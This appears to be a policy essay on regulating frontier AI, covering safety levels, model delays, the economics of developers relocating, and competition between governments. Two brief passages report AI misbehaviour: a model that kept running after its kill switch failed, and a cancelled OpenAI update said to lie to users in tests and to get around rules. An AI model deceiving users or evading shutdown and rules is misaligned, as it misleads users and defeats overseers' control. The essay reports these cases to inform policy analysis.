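A safeguard can be in place and still fail. In another incident, on 20 September, an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The company could have truthfully reported that morning that it had a kill switch installed. A law that requires shutdown measures should therefore also require drills, as building codes require fire drills as well as alarms.

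These incidents are fairly strong evidence that developers weren't ready for the models they already had. They are weaker evidence that the companies broke their frameworks, because the frameworks required so little at that stage. Each level of cumulative requirements therefore has to cover training and testing as well as release. The EU's code would catch such problems late, because it doesn't require the full assessment until a model goes on the market.

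### Models that developers held back

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was more careful with Astra. When it announced in August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for the model, it paused any internal work on it that didn't meet its tighter controls. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. So at least some of the stricter safeguards came before the final rating, as they should. However, OpenAI is the main source for this, and it was rewriting its safety rules at the time.

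The company then cancelled an update, GPT-6.1 Astra. Fladgate reports that the model was good at lying to users in tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to weigh the model's persistence against its unauthorised behaviour. A persistent agent is useful because it keeps trying when its first approach fails, but the same persistence may lead it to get around a rule. OpenAI based the decision on its own judgement, not on a numbered level, and made it just after the incidents had drawn the attention of the president and Congress.

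Anthropic had held a model back earlier in the year, with less public pressure. Amodei says the company had Mythos-class models in February, gave them to selected partners for defensive work, and released them generally in June, once it had better safeguards against hacking. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that the delay lasted four months. Amodei thinks Anthropic lost much of its lead at the time because of the delay, but that it let many companies secure their systems before such models became widely available.

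On 30 November he announced another delay, with Anthropic to start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, at least six weeks late. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted this and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company has set up restricted computing systems to protect its most sensitive weights, fixed more than 18,000 security problems, and moved staff to safety work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also held back the general release of new frontier models.

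Anthropic wanted a higher standard for the next generation, hadn't reached it, and waited. This looks like cumulative requirements working as intended, but there are two serious reasons to doubt it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, says the public never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The post also notes that the October prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences, so this supports the claim that a delay happened, but it also makes the November announcement less new than it seemed. Anthropic also released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

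The delay may also achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that it will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is somewhat higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it has learned when pretraining starts. Under the same forecasting model, if Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new AI model for research from now on, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks.

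A capability delay of two or three days does little to slow AI down, but it's the wrong measure if the aim is to have safeguards ready before training starts. Six weeks may be plenty of time to install better protection for the weights, which don't need it until training produces them. It's unlikely to be enough time to learn how to align a much more capable model. Anthropic has given both security and alignment as reasons for waiting, but hasn't said what result in either would allow training to begin.

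### When a promise becomes a legal duty

The companies' conduct answers one objection to stricter levels, that leading developers can't tighten their safeguards in time or survive a delay. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and was still worth around $1.3 trillion at the end of November. OpenAI delayed its largest training run and cancelled an update, and it remains at the frontier. But both companies are very rich, so their experience is weak evidence of whether a new company with one model and no income could do the same.

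These cases are weak evidence of how a company would behave under a rule it disliked, because Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the rules, judged when their models had triggered them, and chose the length of every delay. Compliance would probably be worse under rules written by somebody else.

The critic Nathan Calvin says that the framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53, California's law, is weaker than the company's scaling policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends both the separate framework and the changes in version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic promised less in the document that California can enforce, which is a reason for the law itself to set minimum duties.

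Binding rules could also discourage some voluntary caution. Developers moved Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex up a level without proof that the models were dangerous. They had chosen the resulting safeguards themselves and could relax them later. If the same decision brought legal duties and the risk of large fines, a company's lawyers might advise it to wait for proof. A law should therefore put the burden of proof on developers from the beginning, because they may not keep taking such precautions voluntarily.

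The case for law is clearest where a company can stop cooperating. For about two years, most leading developers had voluntarily let government testers examine their models. In September, Anthropic decided not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. Fladgate calls this a first for a major model. Nothing required Anthropic to give the institute access.

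Changes to a framework need a different remedy. Companies learn things that justify a new threshold, so a legislature shouldn't forbid revisions. It could instead hold each model to the framework in force when its training began, and let later versions add duties but not remove them. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against sophisticated insiders or delay its release. If the old requirement was unreasonable, the company could ask the regulator for an exemption and publish its reasons before the release.

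## Would developers move?

A developer that can't weaken its framework could still try to escape a strict law by relocating. What it would have to move depends on the law, because a company's legal home, computers, staff and customers can be in different places. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, gives Delaware as the company's state of incorporation and San Francisco as its main office.

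### Four ways to leave

A developer could move its headquarters, its training runs and chips, or its research staff out of a territory, or stop releasing products there. A law can bind companies based in the territory, training done there, or models offered there. The last kind of law, a *market-access rule*, applies no matter where the developer built the model.

| Move | Rule on companies based there | Rule on training done there | Market-access rule |
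|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Escapes | Still bound | Still bound |
| Training and chips | Still bound | Escapes | Still bound |
| Research staff | Still bound | Still bound | Still bound |
| Product releases | Still bound | Still bound | Escapes |

Moving staff out of the territory does not by itself free a developer from any of the rules, although it makes the first two moves easier. A rule on internal use might be an exception if it covered only employees who use the model inside the territory.

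Real laws often combine these approaches. The EU's AI Act binds anyone who puts a model on the European market, including a Californian company with no office in Europe. New York requires large developers to file their statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, so a company would have to stop doing all three there to avoid the requirement. California defines a frontier developer by what it has trained rather than where its office is, so moving to Texas might not exempt a company that still did business in California.

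Market-access rules are hard to escape without giving up customers, but they can fail to cover a model that the company never sells. A developer could train a model abroad and use it only to build the next one. A country could partly close this gap by allowing the successor to be sold there only if the developer shows that it also tested and guarded the internal model. Drug regulators can similarly reject a trial that didn't meet their standards.

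Withdrawing a product doesn't necessarily protect the country that loses it. If a developer breaks a privacy law and then leaves the market, it at least stops collecting that country's data. But if a developer stops selling a dangerous model in France, someone elsewhere can still use the model to attack French hospitals, so France would lose the model's benefits and still face much of the danger.

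### When leaving pays

A company that cares only about money leaves if, over the years it plans for,

Σ Cₜ/(1 + i)ᵗ > M + Σ Rₜ/(1 + i)ᵗ.

Cₜ is the compliance cost the developer would save in year *t*, and M is the one-off cost of moving. Rₜ is the revenue it would lose in year *t*, minus what it would have spent serving the lost customers. The interest rate *i* makes a dollar next year count for less than a dollar today.

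Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer plans five years ahead at an interest rate of 10 per cent, and that complying with a law costs it $500 million a year. If the law applies only to companies based in the country, the developer can escape it by moving its headquarters. The move would cost $1.5 billion and lose the developer $50 million a year in government contracts, but it could keep its other customers. Under a market-access rule, it could escape only by ending its sales in the country, which earn it $4 billion a year after the cost of serving customers.

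| Discounted over five years | Rule on companies based there | Market-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost saved | $1.90 billion | $1.90 billion |
| Cost of moving | $1.50 billion | None |
| Lost revenue | $0.19 billion | $15.16 billion |
| Decision | Leaves | Stays |

The same duties at the same cost would drive the company out under one rule but not the other. Under the market-access rule, the company would gain by withdrawing only if compliance cost more than $4 billion a year. A developer has much less reason to stay in a small market. If it earned only $300 million a year there, it would withdraw rather than spend $500 million on compliance, unless it already had to meet similar duties elsewhere and could reuse the work.

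The saving from moving also depends on enforcement. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so a company willing to break the law to avoid an expensive duty would do better to stay and pay the fine than to spend $1.5 billion on moving. Higher fines make compliance more likely, but they also strengthen the incentive to leave. This is another reason to apply the strictest duties to companies that sell in a jurisdiction as well as to those based there.

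### Levels that make leaving pay later

Cumulative requirements complicate the decision because compliance costs rise over time. Suppose the law binds only companies based in the country, and a company could move abroad for $1.5 billion without losing revenue. Complying costs $100 million a year at level 1, $300 million at level 2 and $1 billion at level 3, and the company expects to reach level 2 in year 3 and level 3 in year 5. At the start of each year, it looks five years ahead.

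| When the company decides | Yearly compliance cost ($ million) | Discounted saving from leaving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100, 100, 300, 300, 1,000 | $1.22 billion | Stays |
| Year 3, if level 2 is the highest | 300 in every year | $1.14 billion | Stays |
| Year 3, if level 3 is coming | 300, 300, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | $2.58 billion | Leaves |

The company leaves while it is still at level 2, because of duties that don't yet apply to it. Publishing the levels in advance gives developers time to prepare their safeguards, but also to plan a move. A government that looked only at how companies reacted to the first level could badly underestimate how many would leave later.

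The cost of moving can also change. If it had risen to $3 billion by year 3, the company would have stayed. For Anthropic, it has probably risen a lot. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that the company has committed more than $500 billion to six computing partners over a decade, including at least $110 billion to Amazon and about $114.5 billion to Google. According to Common Dreams, about 80 per cent of the total is reportedly non-cancellable. A company that broke with its American suppliers might have to pay for computers it could no longer use, though the contracts alone don't determine where its headquarters must be.

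A company that doesn't exist yet has almost no moving costs. Its founders can compare countries before they sign a lease or hire anyone, and even a modest difference in expected compliance costs might decide where they start. Even if moving is too expensive for today's leading developers, safety requirements could still influence where their future rivals set up.

### What compliance costs

Nobody has published a good estimate of Cₜ for a frontier developer under a full set of levels. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an average "high-risk" system costing about €170,000 would need another €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's cost in total. But the estimate concerned products such as software for screening job applicants, and the proposal didn't yet contain the duties for general-purpose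 models. Applying the same percentage to a frontier model would be a mistake, because the cost of a report or an audit doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of the model.

For a frontier developer, lost time could easily cost more than paperwork. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of about $46 billion. If a new model would have increased that by a hypothetical 10 per cent, a six-week delay would cost about $530 million in revenue. The real loss could be much smaller if customers waited, or much larger if they signed long contracts with a rival.

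Safety work also uses computing power. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If spending continued at that rate and a law required 5 per cent of it to go to extra safety tests, those tests would cost the company about $600 million a year.

A pause in training wouldn't necessarily leave the chips idle. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could use some of the spare capacity to serve them. This makes a delay cheaper for a successful company than for a start-up with no customers, and it means that counting the chips a developer takes away from training overstates its loss.

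Besides its biological filters, Anthropic has another safeguard that annoys customers. When it launched Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this carries "real costs" with customers. The company has a reason to advertise its sacrifices, but customers who dislike the restrictions can go to a competitor. A law that imposed the same safeguards on every seller would remove most of that cost, except where customers could get a less restricted model from abroad.

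The developers chose most of these measures themselves, so Cₜ should include only the cost of what a company wouldn't do without the law. For a careful company that may be little more than reports and audits, while for a careless one it could be the whole set of safeguards. Strict levels would therefore give the careless company a stronger reason to leave, though it is the one regulators would most want to keep under their jurisdiction.

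### Why American developers probably can't leave

The US government might stop a developer that wants to leave the country. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical company that moves abroad to free itself from American control. To be independent, the company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it.

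The president can tighten the Export Administration Regulations, which cover AI chips, without asking Congress. These rules treat a company that ships its own chips abroad as exporting them, even if it sells them to nobody. A second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest if he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research thinks he could use this law to stop the movement of money and model weights, and that violations could lead to prison.

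A frontier developer couldn't move in secret, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. It would also need to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand.

A company could abandon its chips and start again abroad, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the computing, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The US government could also press chip manufacturers not to supply the company by threatening their access to American equipment and software. Any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in America would have to refuse the company as a customer. Redwood Research concludes that a company that moved would probably lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead.

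Finally, it predicts that both parties will support such measures because they see AI leadership as a matter of national security. If this is right, developers' threats to leave the country aren't credible, and Congress doesn't need to weaken a law because of them.

Recent events support the claim that the executive branch would act. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models, saying it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. The department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's staff from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June, and it lifted the controls on both models about three weeks after imposing them, according to DW.

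The legal basis for the Commerce Department's June order was uncertain. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

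But a defeat in court would do limited damage to Redwood Research's argument. The novel part of the June order concerned models and remote access to them, while the argument relies mostly on chips and money, over which the president has older and clearer powers. The order is good evidence that the government is willing to act quickly, but weaker evidence of what it can legally do.

### Where that argument stops

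Redwood Research's argument is about established American companies. A developer founded in London or Abu Dhabi would have no American headquarters to move and perhaps few American assets to freeze. The United States could still restrict the developer's supply of chips but would have to justify this to a foreign government.

The argument also depends on the president wanting to stop the company. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, so if a future Congress imposed strict levels over his objections, he might respond to a threatened exit by asking Congress to repeal them. He would probably still block the move, since losing a leading developer would hurt the country's position against China. But a threat to leave can influence legislators who believe it, even if the company could never carry it out.

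None of this helps an individual state. The federal government has no export controls between California and Texas, and an administration that has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws is unlikely to create them. California has to rely on the reach of its law and the value of doing business there.

A gradual move abroad is harder to block than a sudden departure. A company could keep its American data centres and put more of its new ones abroad, or expand a foreign research office year by year. Redwood Research expects a backlash against this too, but it hasn't found good estimates of where each company's computing is now, and a government can't easily object to a shift that it doesn't measure. Redwood also notes that the current administration has been more lenient about chip exports.

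China appears to be restricting exits as well. According to a column in Business Standard, Chinese officials have ordered the developer Moonshot AI to get approval before it takes foreign venture capital, and have discussed banning exports of the best Chinese models. The column also mentions the failure of Meta's $2 billion bid for Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Manus had already moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. It isn't a frontier developer, but its case suggests that moving a company's headquarters may not put it beyond the reach of the government it left.

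### The case that companies choose their jurisdiction

Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that when companies can choose freely, governments compete for them by asking less of them. Tesla and SpaceX have moved their legal homes from Delaware to Texas, and Dropbox was moving its own to Nevada. Delaware has a lot to lose, because about a third of its revenue comes from taxes on the companies that register there.

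AI could make it easier for developers to move abroad. A company that moves will lose some of its staff, because people have homes and families, but software agents can do the same work in any data centre with room for them. As agents do more of the work, companies could give more weight to computing power, cheap electricity and light regulation when they decide where to operate.

The Delaware examples don't show much about safety rules. Reincorporating in Texas is the cheapest kind of move, and it changes the law that governs disputes between a company's shareholders and directors. The company doesn't have to move any chips, and it still has to obey the AI Act if it sells in Europe.

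If the prediction about AI labour is right and agents replace most researchers, M, the cost of moving, will fall for the companies that automate their research first. But those companies will also depend more on chips, which the American government controls more easily than it controls people. The power to stop a data centre from moving will therefore matter more, and losing a few hundred employees to another country will matter less.

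Anthropic offers a small real-life test of whether developers would move, because it has had more reason than most companies to be unhappy with its government. In early 2026 it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. British officials saw an opportunity and drew up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a dual stock market listing, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain, including some 60 researchers (PYMNTS).

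Within about two months of those proposals becoming public, the June order shut down Anthropic's best models. Yet in October the company filed to list its shares in New York and still gave San Francisco as its main office. This suggests that political trouble alone isn't enough to make a large developer leave, though it is only one company's decision, and Britain hadn't proposed that Anthropic move its whole business.

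### What companies have threatened and done

In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In 2025 OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary AI code. Meta refused to sign but continued to operate in Europe.

A similar argument took place in California in 2024. OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, replied that it would cover companies doing business in California wherever they were based. He was right that a company couldn't avoid the bill just by moving its head office, but he didn't address founders who might start elsewhere.

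Companies have been much more willing to hold back products than to move. Google released its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't bring it to the EU until July. Apple began offering its AI features to Americans in October 2024 and to iPhone users in the EU the following spring. Meta went further in 2024 by excluding companies and individuals based in the EU from the licence for some of its Llama models that can process images.

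These disputes were mostly about privacy and competition law, so they are weak evidence of how a developer would react to frontier safety duties. Bard and Apple's features were also only months late, which fits the sum in the earlier table. A company can afford to stay out of a large market for a while, but it loses revenue the whole time.

In 2022, the German organisation appliedAI and its partners asked 113 European AI start-ups about the proposed AI Act, and 16 per cent (about 18 companies) said they were considering stopping AI development or moving out of the EU. The survey is evidence that many founders were worried, but it is weak evidence of how many would move. The question combined two very different decisions, and considering either one did not commit a company to it. Start-ups that disliked the proposal had a reason to sound alarmed, because legislators were still working on it.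 The companies surveyed also weren't frontier developers.

Anthropic chose not to give Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute, which at first looks like an attempt to avoid foreign scrutiny. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that the institute had received Mythos 5 when it launched in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that comparable American organisations did get the new model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received only Mythos 5.

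Later reports make Anthropic's motive less clear. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 25 September, the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British institute tested them. The institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). Anthropic hasn't explained its decision, and may have been following the government's wishes or anticipating them.

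In October the American government reversed its policy and the institute regained early access, NDTV Profit reports in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But the institute still has no legal power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A British market-access rule would have helped only in part. It wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic wasn't offering the model to anyone in Britain. And if the American government had forbidden what the British rule required, Anthropic would have had to keep the model out of Britain.

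### What happened in other industries

New York's licence for cryptocurrency businesses, the BitLicense, suggests what can happen when a single state makes its market expensive to enter. Existing companies faced an application deadline in August 2015. More than a dozen chose to leave, citing application costs of up to $100,000, according to WAMC (2015), a public radio station. The exchange Coinsetter put its own costs at $50,000 over two years (Reason).

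"Leaving" here mostly meant giving up customers in New York. Unbank, for example, switched off its Bitcoin machines in the state. For a start-up with little business there, even $50,000 could be more than its New York customers were worth, so withdrawing made sense under the inequality. A large company could spread the same cost over many more customers.

The wait for a decision may have mattered as much as the fee. More than a year after the deadline, the regulator had issued only two BitLicenses from 25 applications. It had denied four and had 15 pending, and applicants had withdrawn the other four (Fortune (2016)). Fortune also reports that the scheme's creator left the regulator just after it took effect, and that some of the senior staff who understood it soon followed. If an AI regulator took a year over each model, the delay would burden developers far more than the application form.

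These counts come from press reports rather than a controlled study, so they can't show how many companies would have left or closed anyway, and the price of Bitcoin had fallen steeply since late 2013. They do show that companies will leave a state's market when it is small for them and expensive to enter. California's economy is larger, and frontier developers have far more money than those start-ups had, so they are much less likely to leave.

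Economists have studied environmental rules for longer and with better data. Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) compared American counties that failed federal air-quality standards, where factories faced stricter rules, with counties that met them. Between 1972 and 1987, the failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of that production probably went to the cleaner counties, so the national loss was smaller.

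Moves abroad were more modest. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, found that stricter air rules led the affected American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the wider literature in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and concluded that environmental rules can have harmful short-run effects on trade, employment and plant location, especially in industries that pollute or use a lot of energy. But these effects were small compared with general trends in production.

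A factory that leaves a county can still sell to the people who live there, so the closest equivalent in AI is a rule that covers training but not sales. The studies suggest that companies do move in response to such rules, and more readily when they can stay in the same country. California therefore has more reason to worry about losing developers to Texas than Congress has to worry about losing them to Britain. The comparison is limited because air rules only raised factories' costs by a moderate amount, while a strict AI safety level could keep a developer from launching its best product for months.

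Another of these studies, Becker and Henderson's *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (2000), looked at where companies open new plants. It found that failing the federal standards reduced the number of new plants in a county by 26 to 45 per cent in the polluting industries examined. A company choosing where to build a new plant doesn't have to abandon an old one. Frontier developers make this kind of choice whenever they sign a contract for another data centre, and the locations of those data centres would probably reveal a shift abroad years before any developer moved its headquarters.

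## Would governments undercut one another?

A safety rule can lose some of its effect even if every developer stays where it is. Another government might set looser requirements to help its own developers grow faster or to encourage new ones to start there. Users might also switch to models built under lighter rules. Economists call this kind of shift *leakage*.

### Users who switch models

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law's safeguards stop 1,000 people a year from getting dangerous help from the country's own models. If 600 of them try a foreign model and it helps half of them, the law prevents 700 cases instead of 1,000, a leakage of 30 per cent. If the foreign model helped all 600, leakage would be 60 per cent. Leakage therefore depends on how far foreign models lag behind as well as how many people switch.

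The easiest models to switch to are *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, where no company can filter or monitor their use. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have become important suppliers of such models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that developers around the world were turning to Chinese models because they cost less than American ones. This suggests that many would switch if rules made American models much more expensive or restrictive, though it isn't evidence that safety rules drive users away.

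A market-access rule could stop some of this. For example, Z.ai offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, and a law could require Amazon to check any model it hosts. The law couldn't do much about copies people had already downloaded.

### A game between governments and companies

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which each side anticipates the other's next move. Within one country it has four steps:

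1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade the rules.
3. If they evade them, the government either tolerates this or enforces harder, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that causes harm at home.
4. Companies facing tougher enforcement decide whether to leave the market.

The result can therefore be no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or the companies' departure. Google and Meta, for instance, left China rather than obey its censorship laws. The threat in the third step affects the second, because a company that expects the government to give up has little reason to comply.

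Governments also compete for investment, and companies play them off against each other. Lancieri and colleagues derive four possible outcomes for the world.

| Global outcome | How it comes about | Example or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Countries keep different rules and put up with some evasion | Works best when compliance is cheap |
| Harmonisation | The differences become so costly that governments agree on common rules | Competition authorities have brought their merger reviews closer together |
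| One country's rules spread | Companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market everywhere | Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after an EU mandate |
| Fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost | China controls training data and foreign AI systems |

They expect mostly fragmentation, with allies cooperating where it saves money. They also warn that governments could all adopt the same weak requirements if companies persuaded them to. The game has no numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how likely each outcome is, but a small calculation shows what would push governments towards one outcome or another.

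### When lighter rules pay

Suppose two countries share an AI industry worth 10 points a year. If their rules are equally strict or equally light, each gets 5. If only one has light rules, it attracts more of the industry and gets 8, leaving 2 for the other. Accidents cross borders, so each country that chooses light rules reduces its own total and the other's by an average of 2 points a year.

| | B has strict rules | B has light rules |
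|---|---|---|
| A has strict rules | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A has light rules | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If country B has strict rules, country A gets 6 points with light rules and 5 with strict ones. If B has light rules, A gets 1 point with light rules and 0 with strict ones. A therefore does better with light rules either way. B faces the same choice, so both countries choose light rules and get 1 point each, when they could have had 5 each if both had chosen strict rules.

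Let *s* be the share of the industry that a country gains, or avoids losing, by choosing light rules. Let *h* be the accident cost that those rules impose on the country itself. A self-interested government chooses light rules when

s > h.

Here *s* is 3 and *h* is 2. The result is so bad for both countries because each one ignores the fact that the other also loses *h* when it makes its decision.

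| Situation | *s* | *h* | Each government chooses | Each country gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 2 | Light rules | 1 |
| A strict country applies its rules to every model sold there | 1 | 2 | Strict rules | 5 |
| Both governments expect worse accidents | 3 | 4 | Strict rules | 5 |

A market-access rule works by reducing *s*. Developers in the country with lighter rules must still meet the strict rules to sell in the other one, so light rules at home save them less. Fear of accidents works by raising *h*, but only if both governments share it. If only A expects an accident cost of 4, A stays strict while B goes light. A then estimates its own payoff at −2, which is still better than the −3 it would expect from copying B.

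Real governments can also respond to each other over time. If both stay strict for five years, each gets 25 points. If A switches to light rules and B copies it a year later, A gets 6 points in the first year and 1 in each of the next four, or 10 in total. But if B never notices, A gets 30. An agreement therefore depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing, which is much harder for work inside an AI company than for a published law.

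Requirements at higher levels cost more to meet, so a government can attract more business by waiving them. Waiving them also does more harm, because the models are more dangerous. Two countries that easily agree on a first level of testing and reporting could still disagree over a third level that delays their best models by months.

### The argument about China

People who say that strict American rules would hand the lead to China believe that *s* is enormous, since it includes military and political power as well as business. InfoCom reports that President Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for milder rules. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

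Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice". He is a law professor at Peking University, and he defines it as the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight could remove. He argues that it fails even if national security is all that matters, because it depends on three false assumptions:

- A country that deregulates gains a lasting lead.
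- Regulation slows innovation a lot.
- Getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer.

Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because on a test with a maximum score of 100, the gap must shrink as both countries' models approach full marks, even if one country remains just as many months behind. The figures are also from 2025. The gap is probably narrowing, though, since The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Chinese start-ups made significant progress in closing it in the summer of 2026.

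Abiri concludes that it isn't worth giving up safety for an advantage that will soon disappear, but an opponent could reply that a country with a short lead can't risk any delay. The effect on the lead depends on whether a rule delays each model once or slows down progress itself. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A 30-day review before each release would cut their lead in released models to five months and leave it there, because they could work on the next model during the review. A rule that made progress 10 per cent slower would shorten the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in five years.

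That assumes China keeps up its pace. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes Chinese companies as "fast followers". If they learn partly from American models, an American slowdown would leave them less to learn from. Amodei also wants stronger measures to stop rivals from distilling American models. These would protect the lead without weakening any safety requirement.

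On innovation, Abiri says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But carmakers had years to design cleaner cars, whereas a frontier model can lose its lead within weeks. He is more convincing on security. If rivals soon catch up, a country that drops its safeguards gets a brief advantage before more people have dangerous models. He goes too far in saying that deregulation "guarantees" that countries will deploy systems they can't control, since developers could still be careful voluntarily.

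The China argument is weakest against rules on protecting model weights. A Chinese company that stole an American model's weights would catch up immediately, so these rules protect the American lead. The argument is strongest against waiting periods before a company may use a new model for research, which directly slow progress. A legislator who worries about China should therefore object to particular rules rather than to the whole idea of stricter levels.

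The United States can also protect its lead more directly by restricting China's access to chips. Yet in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, Lau and colleagues report. In November it tightened the rules on Chinese developers renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. It is hard to see why the lead would justify fewer safeguards at home if it didn't justify refusing the chip sales.

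### China's own restrictions

Chinese developers also face strict content controls and a licensing regime. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The capabilities of American models such as Mythos had added to the officials' concern.

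On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of its most advanced models. The thresholds include 2 trillion parameters, 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and a ranking among the world's ten best models. News reports differ on whether they apply to all models or only those trained on data that China considers important to its security. The Commerce Ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and help keep AI under human control. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, which ChinaTalk says had never happened with earlier drafts.

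This shows that Beijing will restrict its AI companies when it sees a reason to, but not that China would slow down if America did. The proposal limits what leaves the country, and a Chinese developer could still train as powerful a model as it liked.

The exemptions also suggest that safety isn't the only motive. Foreigners could still use covered models over the internet, where the provider can at least watch for misuse. But exports involving open-source AI would get streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, even though open weights are harder to control. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, but isn't doing so. For now, other countries can't rely on China to stop leakage through open models.

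### What governments have done

American states show little sign of a race to the bottom, in which each would weaken its rules to win developers from the others. New York modelled its law on California's, Illinois added audits, and a Michigan bill would also require them. Utah's frontier bill, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, had the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Most states have no frontier law, which could also be a way to undercut their neighbours, but legislators have many other reasons for not passing one.

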